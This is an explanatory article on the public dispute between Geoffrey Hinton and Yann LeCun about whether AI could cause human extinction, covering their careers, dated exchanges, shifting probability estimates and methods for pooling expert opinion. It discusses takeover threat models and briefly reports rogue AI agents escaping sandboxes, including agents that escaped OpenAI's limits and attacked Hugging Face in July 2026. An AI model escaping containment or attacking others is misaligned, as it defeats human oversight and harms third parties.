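# The public dispute between Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton over whether AI could cause human extinction

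## Hinton, LeCun and the dates of their exchanges

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun are computer scientists who helped found deep learning, the method behind almost all current artificial intelligence. They met in 1985, worked in the same Toronto laboratory for a little over a year, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio. Since the spring of 2023 they have disagreed in public about whether AI could cause human extinction. Hinton puts the chance at 10 to 20 per cent over about three decades, while LeCun calls the idea preposterous.

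Hinton and LeCun agree that machines will one day be more intelligent than people. They disagree about how soon that will happen, whether today's systems are a step towards it, and whether people could stay in charge afterwards. The dispute has practical consequences, above all for whether companies should publish powerful models for anyone to download and run.

### Neural networks, backpropagation and language models

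A neural network is a computer program, loosely modelled on the brain, made of simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results plus an adjustable number b, and applies a fixed function f to the sum. Its output is y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The weights start out random, and training changes them until the network gives useful answers. The idea was eccentric when Hinton took it up. In *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, Wright (2026) recalls that most AI researchers of the time wanted machines to reason by manipulating symbols, much as a mathematician does, while Hinton put his hopes in patterns of connection.

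During training, backpropagation works out which of a network's many weights to change after a wrong answer. Suppose an engineer feeds in a picture of a handwritten 7, and the network's output for "7" is 0.2 when it should be 1. The algorithm measures the error E at the output, then works backwards layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much E would change if each weight w changed slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error: w ← w − η ∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. After enough examples, the network recognizes sevens that were not in its training data. LeCun told Mitchell in an interview on *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the history of the field, that earlier researchers missed the method mostly because their units were binary. A unit that can only be on or off has no slope, which the algorithm needs to calculate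 the effect of each weight on the error.

A large language model, or LLM, is a neural network trained on text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. LeCun points out in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that the list of possible tokens is finite, so the network can give each one a probability. Backpropagation adjusts the weights whenever the true next token had too low a probability. Developers usually then train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks, for instance by having people rate its answers and adjusting the weights so that good answers score higher. Whatever the model has learned about the meanings of words comes from the prediction task rather than from a dictionary, which is one reason Wright thinks such systems are so hard to predict.

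### From Paris to Toronto

Hinton began graduate work at the University of Edinburgh in 1972, three years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had published *Perceptrons*, a book about an early kind of neural network. Most of the field read it as proof that neural networks were hopeless. "People thought I was just completely crazy," Hinton says in Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*.

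LeCun came to the subject through Papert. As an engineering student in Paris around 1980, he picked up the transcript of a debate between the linguist Noam Chomsky and the psychologist Jean Piaget on whether language is innate. Papert, who was on Piaget's team, praised the perceptron for how much it could learn, about ten years after the book. LeCun searched the library for people working on such machines and found almost nobody outside Japan, but he decided to do a doctorate on them anyway. His adviser, Maurice Milgram, knew nothing about neural networks and agreed to sign the papers because LeCun seemed clever enough to manage alone.

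LeCun's doctoral thesis, completed at Université Pierre et Marie Curie in 1987, contained an early form of backpropagation that he had developed independently. It sent target values back through the layers, whereas the standard algorithm sends back gradients. LeCun described it to Terry Sejnowski, a collaborator of Hinton's, at a workshop in France early in 1985, and Sejnowski went home and told Hinton about a "kid in France" working along similar lines, as LeCun recalls in Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio* (2019). Late that year Hinton came to a French conference, read LeCun's paper in the proceedings and went looking for him. The paper was in French, but Hinton could follow the mathematics, and he was working on backpropagation himself but had not yet published anything on it. LeCun told Mitchell that he and Hinton could finish each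 other's sentences. The next summer Hinton invited LeCun, who was still a student, to a summer school at Carnegie Mellon University and gave him a slot to present his algorithm.

LeCun worked in Hinton's group in Toronto from mid-1987 to October 1988. He usually calls the job a postdoc, but his *Biographical Sketch* gives his title as research associate. He spent much of the time programming a neural-network simulator that he had begun in Paris with a younger student, Léon Bottou, and Hinton got the impression that he was doing nothing. By early 1988 the simulator was running the first convolutional networks, on characters that LeCun had drawn with his mouse. A convolutional network applies the same small feature detectors at every position in an image, so it can recognise a shape anywhere in the image.

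Hinton, who is about twelve years older than LeCun, noticed his work when LeCun was a student, drew him into a very small research community and gave him his first job after his doctorate. Some accounts call Hinton his mentor, which is fair in that sense but misleading if it suggests that Hinton trained him. LeCun arrived with a Paris degree and an algorithm of his own, and by his account he had settled on the plan for convolutional networks while finishing his thesis. Their argument since 2023 has been between long-standing equals.

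### Bell Labs, the revival and the Turing Award

LeCun joined a group at Bell Labs in New Jersey that owned about 7,000 images of handwritten digits from postal codes, a huge collection for 1988. Within two months his networks had beaten every earlier result on those images. Engineers at the company turned the work into machines for reading cheques, which by the early 2000s handled 10 to 20 per cent of all cheques in the United States.

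The field still lost interest in neural networks. Researchers moved to methods with a tidier mathematical theory, such as support vector machines, which had come out of LeCun's own group, and neural networks became, as LeCun puts it, "the topic of mockery". He also lost the cheque project when AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, broke itself up in 1996, and he spent about five years on image compression.

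LeCun went back to neural networks in 2002 and became a professor at New York University (NYU) the following year. Around then Hinton, who had returned to Canada after some years in Britain, started a programme with money from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), and he, LeCun and Bengio set out to win other researchers back to the field. People still laughed at the term "neural network", so the three called the approach "deep learning", which meant only that the machine had several layers to train. In 2007 the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, refused them a workshop, so the three held a "pirate" one with CIFAR's money, and hundreds of people came.

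The turning point for neural networks came in late 2012, when Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won the ImageNet contest, in which programs identify the objects in photographs, by a wide margin. Their entry was a convolutional network, LeCun's design, running on graphics chips. Not long before, reviewers for a leading computer-vision conference had rejected a paper in which LeCun's group reported state-of-the-art results from such a network, at fifty times the speed of its nearest rival. By 2014, LeCun says, the same conference would not accept a paper that didn't use neural networks.

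Both men spent decades in a minority that proved right, and both drew a lesson from it. LeCun told Mitchell that scientific communities dismiss evidence until it becomes incontrovertible. Hinton advised young researchers with good intuitions to follow them, whatever others say. Neither is inclined to give way because many experts disagree with him, although each cites expert opinion against the other.

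Technology companies hired them both within about a year of ImageNet. Hinton went to Google, where he worked part-time for a decade, according to WHDH's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers*. LeCun joined Facebook, now Meta, in December 2013 to start a research laboratory. He set Mark Zuckerberg three conditions: the laboratory would publish its research, he would stay in New York, and he would keep his NYU post.

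ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019) attributes the prize to breakthroughs that made deep neural networks central to computing. The winners were not yet disagreeing publicly about extinction. When Communications of the ACM asked them about AI's dangers that year, Hinton named autonomous weapons, and LeCun named government surveillance and companies that ignore bias in their algorithms. LeCun added that the smartest AI systems had less common sense than a house cat. As late as 2022, the two were on the same side of the field's main public argument, both rejecting the claim of the psychologist Gary Marcus and others that deep learning had "hit a wall".

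### Hinton leaves Google

At the start of 2023, Hinton was a vice president and engineering fellow at Google, and LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on an LLM, about a month earlier.

On Monday 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Hinton had left Google. He said on Twitter the same day that he had left to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google". He added that the company had acted very responsibly, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), because he thought *Times* readers might conclude that he had left in order to attack his employer. In later posts, which Truth or Fiction reproduces, he conceded that he had perhaps over-reacted and said he was "just correcting a nuance".

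Hinton told the *Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Two days later, he told a Massachusetts Institute of Technology conference by video that humanity's survival was under threat once "smart things can outsmart us", and that he was not sure the problem had a solution, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune.

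LeCun's disagreement was in print within days. Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* quotes an *MIT Technology Review* interview in which he forecast "a new renaissance for humanity" and rejected the idea that machines would dominate people just because they were smarter.

Since then, Hinton has shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and LeCun has left Meta. The prize recognised, among other things, Hinton's work on Boltzmann machines, a type of neural network from the 1980s. LeCun had first heard of him partly through that work. *The rise of Yann LeCun* (Smith, 2025) summarises a *Financial Times* report that LeCun was telling colleagues in November 2025 that he planned to leave Meta. Zuckerberg had turned the company towards releasing LLM products quickly, while LeCun publicly doubted that LLMs would ever reason or plan as people do. By early 2026 he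 was executive chairman of a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. He is working there on world models, which predict the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. His move is also relevant to the argument over motives, because it ended his tie to the employer whose interests his critics had pointed to.

### The exchanges in order

Much of the apparent debate between Hinton and LeCun comes from reporters placing their separate remarks side by side. The best-known phrase in the dispute, for example, dates from 13 June 2023, when LeCun called the threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" at a press event in Paris where Meta was presenting its research. Kahn (2023) reported the remark from the event in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*. Two days later, Taylor (2023) set the phrase beside Hinton's talk of a "nightmare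 scenario" in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. LeCun was dismissing a general fear, and nothing in the report suggests that he was answering Hinton.

Hinton and LeCun argued directly on X (formerly Twitter) in the autumn of 2023. VentureBeat covered the first round at the end of October. It began after Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, accused big technology companies of lying about some AI risks to bring on regulation and shut out competitors. Hinton objected, LeCun replied to Hinton, and Hinton replied to another of LeCun's posts. Benzinga's *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'* (Jain, 2023), dated 1 November, covers a sharper exchange from the same days about releasing AI models openly. The dispute doesn't seem to have ended their friendship. LeCun posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio, with a caption about people who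 disagree on important things and stay "good friends".

Hinton and LeCun argued again in late November, just after OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive. In *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, Marcus lists the subjects as whether deep learning understands anything and how governments should regulate AI. Software engineers outside the field were following too. *Disagreement on LLMs*, a post on a forum for people who build with these models, recommends the exchange as a sign of how far two leading experts can differ about how an LLM works.

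LeCun has continued to make the case on his own. He told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S.", a remark TechSpot also reported. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he turned to the harm that such talk does. The same year he attacked a forecast of job losses by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dario Is Wrong* reports that he warned the public not to listen to alarming statements by AI leaders, including Hinton and himself.

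In the table, "direct" means that one man replied to the other or disagreed with him by name. "Separate" means that he was speaking to a reporter or the public, even if the press later paired his remarks with the other man's.

| Date | What happened | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | LeCun rejects the idea that smarter machines would dominate people; Smithsonian Magazine prints this in an article on Hinton's warnings | Separate |
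| 13 June 2023 | LeCun calls the threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" in Paris, in remarks that the BBC and others report | Separate |
| Late October 2023 | Hinton and LeCun reply to each other on X after Ng's accusation against big technology companies (VentureBeat) | Direct |
| Late October 2023 | Hinton compares open release of AI models to open-sourcing nuclear weapons, and LeCun rejects the analogy (Benzinga) | Direct |
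| Late November 2023 | They argue over whether LLMs understand anything (Marcus) | Direct |
| Late November 2023 | Hinton objects to how little weight LeCun gives other experts on the risk of an AI takeover | Direct |
| October 2024 | LeCun gives the *Wall Street Journal* his "complete B.S." verdict (TechSpot) | Separate |
| December 2024 | Hinton, on BBC radio, puts the chance of extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent | Separate |
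| August 2025 | Hinton proposes giving AI something like maternal instincts, and LeCun responds with his own plan for built-in guardrails | Direct |
| May 2026 | LeCun calls fears of extinction "extremely destructive" (Axios) | Separate |
| 2026 | LeCun, disputing Amodei's forecast about jobs, names Hinton and himself among those whose statements should not alarm the public (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) | Separate |

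## How likely each thinks extinction is, and how far he defers to other experts

Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction is the best-known number in the dispute. LeCun has mostly responded in words rather than numbers, and the one figure attributed to him is about a thousand times smaller. A gap that wide is odd between two people who know the field equally well. In November 2023 Hinton used it to argue that LeCun could hold so low an estimate only by giving almost no weight to anyone else's.

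### What the number has to specify

A probability of extinction means little unless the speaker says which event he means, by what date, and whether he has adjusted his estimate for other people's views.

Reports most often go wrong by confusing extinction with takeover. Extinction means that all humans die, while takeover means that AI systems gain control that humans cannot reverse. People might survive a takeover, so someone can think takeover likely and extinction unlikely. Extinction could also happen without takeover, for instance if somebody used AI to design a virus. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, said that AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of killing all humans within ten years. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher,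 in support. But Christiano described a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which is takeover.

The time span matters because risk adds up. If the risk is the same h every year, the chance of disaster within T years is 1 − (1 − h)^T. A 15 per cent chance over thirty years is therefore about 0.5 per cent a year, and a 10 per cent chance over ten years is about 1 per cent a year. The second estimate looks lower but implies about twice the yearly risk. Nobody thinks the yearly risk from AI is constant, but the calculation shows why a percentage without a date is hard to compare with anything.

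Anyone combining several experts' estimates needs to know whether the experts have already adjusted them toward their colleagues' views. Suppose an expert privately puts the risk at 50 per cent but announces 15 because colleagues put it at 5. A reader who averages the 15 with one colleague's 5 gets 10 per cent, but this counts the colleagues' views twice, because the 15 already reflects them. The average of the two private views is 27.5 per cent.

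### Hinton's figures in order

In March 2023, a few weeks before Hinton left Google, CBS News asked him about the chance of AI wiping out humanity. He said only that it was "not inconceivable". That October he was much more definite about AI taking over. "My guess is that they will take over," he told an audience at Convocation Hall, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. He called it his best guess and said he hoped he was wrong. He gave neither a number nor a date, but a best guess is normally something the speaker thinks more likely than not, which suggests he put the chance of takeover above 50 per cent.

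In 2024 Hinton said he thought the existential threat was more than 50 per cent, but "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He said a plausible figure that took account of everybody he knew was 10 to 20 per cent. In a question-and-answer session that year with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, he explained his starting estimate differently. He said he tended to be "slightly depressive" and thought "we haven't got a clue, so 50% is a good number", but he moderated that figure because others thought they did have some clue.

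These are different reasons for starting near 50. Someone who has weighed the arguments and finds disaster slightly more likely than not has evidence to offer. Saying 50 out of ignorance, however, follows a rule that gives odd results, since it would also assign 50 per cent to AI curing all disease, or to any other outcome about which people know nothing. If Hinton said 50 because he had no idea, his figure gives other experts little reason to raise their own estimates, and he was right to move a long way from it.

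In December 2024, the presenter of BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme asked Hinton whether he had changed his view that there was a one in ten chance of catastrophe. "Not really, 10 to 20," he said, referring to the next thirty years. Sajid Javid, the former chancellor, who was guest-editing the programme, remarked that the figure was going up. "If anything," Hinton answered. The *Guardian* and others then reported that he had shortened the odds. That claim is poorly supported, because he had given the same range in the same words months earlier, and he said "not really" when asked whether his view had changed. At most, he had widened his estimate from 10 per cent to a range starting at 10 per cent.

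In the spring of 2025, Hinton gave the same range for AI takeover rather than extinction. TechSpot quotes him as saying there was a "10 to 20 percent chance that these things will take over", though he called this "just a wild guess". If he meant both statements exactly, he thinks takeover would almost always end in extinction. More likely, he uses one range for very bad outcomes and doesn't separate the two.

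In 2026 Hinton shortened the time span of his estimate. On 9 September he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10 per cent seemed a not unreasonable estimate of the chance of AI killing everyone, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Business Insider. He added that nobody knew how to arrive at a proper estimate, but that to say only 1 per cent would be silly. The presenter had asked him about Coxon's claim, which had a ten-year limit. Hinton said he had once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. Ten per cent over one decade is a higher yearly risk than 10 to 20 per cent over three decades, so a report that Hinton had raised his estimate would have been better justified in September 2026 than in December 2024.

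Six weeks later, *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026), an interview in *El País*, quoted him in its headline as saying, "I'm not a doomer. I think there's a 1% chance it will destroy us". This fits none of his other estimates, and 1% is the number he had called silly on *Newsnight*. It also conflicts with the *Guardian* interview of 13 October, where he was still defending his warning against a critic of the 10 to 20 per cent figure. A headline that gives no time span is weak evidence that he has cut his estimate by a factor of ten, but it is a direct quotation, and anyone who cites Hinton's "current" figure after October 2026 has to account for it.

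| Date | Hinton's estimate | Event | Time span | Own or adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | "Not inconceivable" | Extinction | None | Own |
| October 2023 | "Best guess", no number | Takeover | None | Own |
| 2024 | More than 50 per cent | "Existential threat" | None | Own |
| 2024 | 10 to 20 per cent | "Existential threat" | None | Adjusted |
| December 2024 | 10 to 20 per cent | Extinction | Thirty years | Not stated |
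| Spring 2025 | 10 to 20 per cent, "a wild guess" | Takeover | None | Not stated |
| September 2026 | About 10 per cent | Extinction | About ten years | Not stated |
| October 2026 | 1 per cent | "Destroy us" | None | Not stated |

### LeCun's figures in order

LeCun developed his position in April 2023 during a long quarrel on Twitter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. LeCun accused him of scaremongering about an asteroid that did not exist. He wrote that it was "preposterous" to think intelligent systems would inevitably want to take over, or would destroy humanity through negligence. "They would have to be specifically designed to do so," he wrote, and people would obviously design them not to. He thought the worst that could happen was that engineers could not find a good way to make such machines safe and so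 would not deploy them.

That last remark explains his low estimate. He was saying that people would notice a dangerous design and stop, not that every possible design is harmless. The risk is therefore the probability that the available designs are dangerous multiplied by the probability that somebody deploys one anyway. If the first were 20 per cent, for example, the second would have to be one in 2,000 for the total to be 0.01 per cent. So his estimate depends as much on his view of companies and governments as on his view of machines.

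The asteroid came up again later in 2023, this time as a comparison of odds. The campaign group PauseAI's list of well-known people's estimates puts LeCun at under 0.01 per cent, with the note "less likely than an asteroid". The comparison implies a much lower maximum than 0.01 per cent, which is one in ten thousand. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that an asteroid or comet has about a one in a million chance of destroying humanity's future in the next century. LeCun may well have meant the remark as a dismissal rather than a numerical estimate.

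LeCun gave no numbers with his "preposterously ridiculous" remark of June 2023 or his "complete B.S." remark of October 2024. In an interview that *Fortune* published on 1 October 2026, he said that he did not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and that he had "zero concerns". *Fortune* applied the second phrase to human extinction, but Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, applies it to the recent run of incidents with rogue AI agents, which LeCun blamed on "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. Under either reading, being unworried about something is different from giving it a probability of zero.

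LeCun's estimate has hardly changed in three and a half years, unlike Hinton's. LeCun's is also much less exact, since his public statements don't show whether he puts the chance of extinction nearer one in a thousand or one in a million.

### The exchange of November 2023

Hinton complained on X that LeCun, by considering the risk of an AI takeover minuscule, was putting a big weight on his own opinion and a minuscule weight on the opinions of many other equally qualified experts. LeCun answered that those experts relied on assumptions he considered false, chiefly that today's language models lead to superhuman intelligence and that intelligence brings a wish to dominate.

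Hinton argued that LeCun gives no real weight to the opinions of other experts. He pointed out that LeCun's estimate of the chance of extinction is tiny, while many people as well qualified as LeCun have much higher estimates. Anyone who gave those people's opinions real weight, he reasoned, would end up with an estimate that was not tiny. LeCun in effect accepted this conclusion and defended it, on the grounds that he had looked at the reasons behind the others' opinions and found them bad.

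Earlier that year, LeCun had described the balance of opinion differently. In a Facebook discussion in April 2023, he told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that neither Bengio nor Hinton believed AI was going to kill everyone "with any significant probability". Aaronson replied that Bengio had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems and had written about possible catastrophe, and that Hinton had just called human extinction "not inconceivable". LeCun then narrowed his claim, writing that Bengio was worried about catastrophic disruption of political, economic and environmental systems, and probably not about an uncontrollable "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump in a machine's abilities.

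LeCun had some excuse, since Hinton was still at Google and had said little. But if LeCun thought Hinton and Bengio's agreement with him was worth mentioning in April, he should have given some weight to their disagreement with him in November, and there is no sign that he did.

### Two views of disagreement between peers

Philosophers have argued since the mid-2000s about how a person should respond when an epistemic peer, someone with similar evidence and competence, disagrees. In a 2007 example from David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic each work out everyone's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks the first friend should become much less confident in $43 and consider $45 about equally likely, even if $43 is correct. She can't use her own calculation to show that she is the reliable one, because that calculation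 is in question.

Adam Elga stated a general rule the same year. When you learn that someone disagrees with you, you should give yourself the same chance of being right that you would have given yourself beforehand in the event of a disagreement. With a true peer, that chance is one half. Elga argued for this "equal weight view" on the grounds that the alternative would permit a kind of cheating, in which a person sides with himself in a hundred disagreements, counts himself right each time, and concludes that he has better judgment.

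Thomas Kelly defends standing firm in a disagreement, at least sometimes. In a 2005 paper he argued that what matters is who has responded correctly to the evidence. If the evidence supports one conclusion, the person who saw that has a better claim than the one who missed it, and their disagreement does not make them equal. By 2010 he had moderated this view. He now held that the opinions of peers are themselves evidence, which a reasonable person weighs together with the original evidence and arguments. He also objected to giving both sides' opinions equal weight. Suppose two people badly misread the evidence and put the probability of a claim at 70 and 90 per cent, when the evidence supports 20. Equal weighting implies that they would become perfectly reasonable by meeting at 80.

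Hinton's 2024 remarks are a good example of what Christensen and Elga recommend. He noticed that competent people disagreed with him and moved most of the way towards their view. LeCun's reply is an example of Kelly's position, which lets him keep his own view only if his reasons are in fact the better ones. That position gives an outsider no reason to believe LeCun beyond the arguments themselves.

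Elga also described a case in which people need not defer to those who disagree with them, and it fits LeCun rather well. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and about many connected moral questions. Ann already thinks Beth is wrong about most of those, so she has no reason to think Beth is as likely as she is to be right about abortion, and she does not consider Beth a peer. LeCun and Hinton likewise disagree about what language models understand, how soon machines will overtake people and what goals those machines would have. LeCun can therefore regard Hinton as his equal on neural networks but as someone with a poor record on everything that bears on extinction. However, Hinton can argue the same way about LeCun, and the more two experts disagree, the more easily each can use this argument to dismiss the other.

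### Pooling the estimates

How much weight counts as "minuscule" depends on how one combines probabilities. The simplest way is linear pooling, a weighted average. If A is a person's own probability, B is the other experts' and w is the weight he puts on his own, the pooled probability is P = wA + (1 − w)B. The inputs below are illustrative, because LeCun has never published a figure for his view before and after considering other people's.

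If LeCun's own estimate is 0.01 per cent and the other experts' is 10 per cent, weighting the two equally gives a probability of extinction of about 5 per cent. To arrive at 0.1 per cent, he would have to give all the other experts together about 0.9 per cent of the weight (0.991 × 0.01 + 0.009 × 10 ≈ 0.1). By this calculation, Hinton's word "minuscule" is accurate.

A common alternative averages the log odds. The odds of an event are P/(1 − P), and the method takes the weighted average of their logarithms:

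ln(P/(1 − P)) = w ln(A/(1 − A)) + (1 − w) ln(B/(1 − B))

LeCun's 0.01 per cent has log odds of about −9.21, and the others' 10 per cent about −2.20. If he gives the other experts equal weight, he ends at the midpoint, −5.70, which converts to 0.33 per cent, or about one chance in 300. Linear pooling gave one in 20. To reach 0.1 per cent, whose log odds are −6.91, he has to move about a third of the way from his figure to theirs, so by this method someone who says 0.1 per cent may be giving other experts 33 per cent of the weight. Hinton's inference from a tiny estimate to a tiny weight therefore holds under linear pooling but fails under this method, which is also reasonable.

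The advantage of log-odds pooling is that the result doesn't depend on whether people pool before or after they learn something new. Suppose both parties see evidence that multiplies the odds of disaster by ten. Under log-odds pooling, the pooled odds go up tenfold in either order. Under linear pooling, the pair reach 35 per cent if they pool first and then update, but 26 per cent if they update first. The drawback of log-odds pooling is that if anyone says exactly zero, the pooled probability is also zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and no weight on the others can outweigh it.

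Linear pooling suits a dispute in which one side's picture of the world is right and the other's is wrong, but nobody knows which. This looks like such a dispute, because LeCun's answer to Hinton was about assumptions. The risk is 10 per cent if the others' assumptions are correct and 0.01 per cent if they are not. If q is the probability that they are correct, LeCun's overall estimate in per cent should be 10q + 0.01(1 − q), and a total of 0.1 per cent means that q is about 0.9 per cent. The weight he gives other experts is therefore his probability of being wrong about how AI will develop, and to stay at 0.1 per cent he must be about 99 per cent sure that he is right. Few people have earned that much confidence about the future of a technology, and the confident majority was wrong about neural networks for decades.

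Hinton's announced figure implies how much weight he gives his own view. If his own view is 50 per cent, the other experts' is 5 per cent and he announces 15 per cent, then 15 = 50w + 5(1 − w), where w is the weight on his own view, and w is 22 per cent. Averaging in log odds instead gives 41 per cent. By either measure he has deferred a good deal, but less than he would by weighting all experts equally, since one expert among a hundred peers would then keep 1 per cent of the weight.

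### Who counts as a peer

The discussion above assumes that the people on the other side are peers, but it isn't obvious that anyone is a peer on the question of extinction. Hinton and LeCun know how to make neural networks learn. Forecasting what societies will do with those networks over thirty years is a different skill, and building them gives little feedback on such forecasts. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, goes further and argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable as commentators, because most of their predictions have failed. If Ball is right, LeCun should give less weight to Hinton's estimate of 10 per cent, and should reduce the weight he gives his own estimate of 0.01 per cent by just as much.

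Arguing with Yudkowsky, who has no degree, LeCun wrote that scientists learn not to delude themselves by doing a doctorate, getting their work past an adviser and passing peer review. Hinton and Bengio have done all three, so LeCun can't call them unqualified by that standard, which may be why he attacks their assumptions.

The number of experts who hold a view is weaker evidence when their judgments aren't independent. If the errors of n people have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as informative as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent people. At a correlation of 0.2, the average of 2,778 researchers is as informative as that of about five independent ones. AI researchers read the same papers and attend the same conferences, and several of the most alarmed are Hinton's friends, former students or colleagues. Those who aren't alarmed also influence each other. Hinton's "many other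 equally qualified experts" may therefore provide rather few independent judgments, which weakens his charge, although LeCun's own view still counts as one judgment at most.

In *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, Marcus finds it ironic that Hinton accused LeCun in November 2023 of ignoring contrary opinion, because he thinks Hinton did the same. In a talk in Toronto, Hinton had said that Marcus was "confabulating" when he claimed that neural networks don't understand what they read. Marcus complains that Hinton made him look isolated, although Hinton knew well that LeCun held the same view and had argued for it with him in public on 25 November 2023.

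The dates contradict part of this. Marcus himself places the talk in October, so Hinton could hardly have been answering an argument LeCun made in late November. But LeCun had publicly doubted language models well before then, and Hinton's tone was dismissive. Hinton seems to defer selectively. He moves a long way towards others' views on the size of the risk, where he thinks nobody has a clue, but he is as firm as LeCun on whether language models understand, because he thinks he knows the answer. Marcus adds that almost all experts in classical, symbol-based AI would side against Hinton, which makes it unclear whom Hinton includes when he speaks of everybody he knows.

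### What surveys of researchers found

Surveys are the obvious way to avoid choosing experts by acquaintance. The most recent one discussed here, by Severin Field in 2025, asked 111 AI experts about their beliefs and their knowledge of safety research rather than for a probability. Field found that 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and that the experts fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue the same subgoals, such as gaining resources. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Treating experts as peers assumes that they share the same evidence, and many of Field's respondents plainly did not. This pattern doesn't apply to LeCun,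 who knows the argument for instrumental convergence and rejects it.

In the largest survey, from autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts polled 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents put the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, as JLW Newsletter (2026) reports. The question set no date and covered something close to takeover as well as extinction.

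The mean, which gives every answer equal weight, is 16.2 per cent and falls inside Hinton's range. The median, the estimate of the researcher in the middle, is about a third of that, because a minority with very high estimates pulls the mean up. Hinton can say that his figure matches what the field believes on average, but a critic can say that most of the field thinks it too high. Even the median is 500 times LeCun's figure of 0.01 per cent.

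These answers do not reflect firm, worked-out probabilities, however. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by human inability to control advanced AI. That event is part of the one in the first question, so it can't be more probable, yet its median was 10 per cent, twice as high. A variant with a limit of 100 years got 5 per cent, the same as the version with no limit.

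AI Impacts had found the same medians, 5 and 10 per cent, among about 740 respondents in 2022. In 2016 it had found a median of 5 per cent for an outcome it described as "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The medians stayed surprisingly steady given how much AI changed between 2016 and 2023. This may be because people say 5 per cent when they think something is unlikely but don't want to rule it out. All these answers predate July 2026, when AI agents escaped OpenAI's limits and attacked the company Hugging Face.

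In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that comes closer to testing the philosophers' theories. It paid specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, to exchange evidence and arguments for months. At the end, the AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. The two groups had barely converged. If the superforecasters are the relevant experts, the best available estimate is about 40 times LeCun's and about one-fortieth of the middle of Hinton's range.

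Smaller collections of opinion mainly show how easy it is to pick experts who support a given view. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of the campaigning book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes researchers' estimates of 50 per cent, 70 per cent and more than 80 per cent. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gave the highest of these in 2023 and said his estimate had been about 20 per cent two years earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave the 70 per cent estimate, called anyone below about 20 per cent "very unreasonable", a description that would cover most of Hinton's range. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* asked five experts, and three said no.

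### Huang's objection and Hinton's bus

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected in September 2026 to estimating the odds of extinction at all. On Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast, he said Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent was "not grounded on science" and added, "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions" (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*). He also called such predictions irresponsible (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*) and "hurtful" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*).

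The remark about Hinton's record is exaggerated but partly justified. In 2016 Hinton said that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years, and it did not. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* records that he has admitted the mistake and put his error at about a factor of three. This is a good reason to doubt his sense of timing. But he also predicted for thirty years, when nearly everyone disagreed, that neural networks would work. He was right, and Nvidia made much of its fortune as a result.

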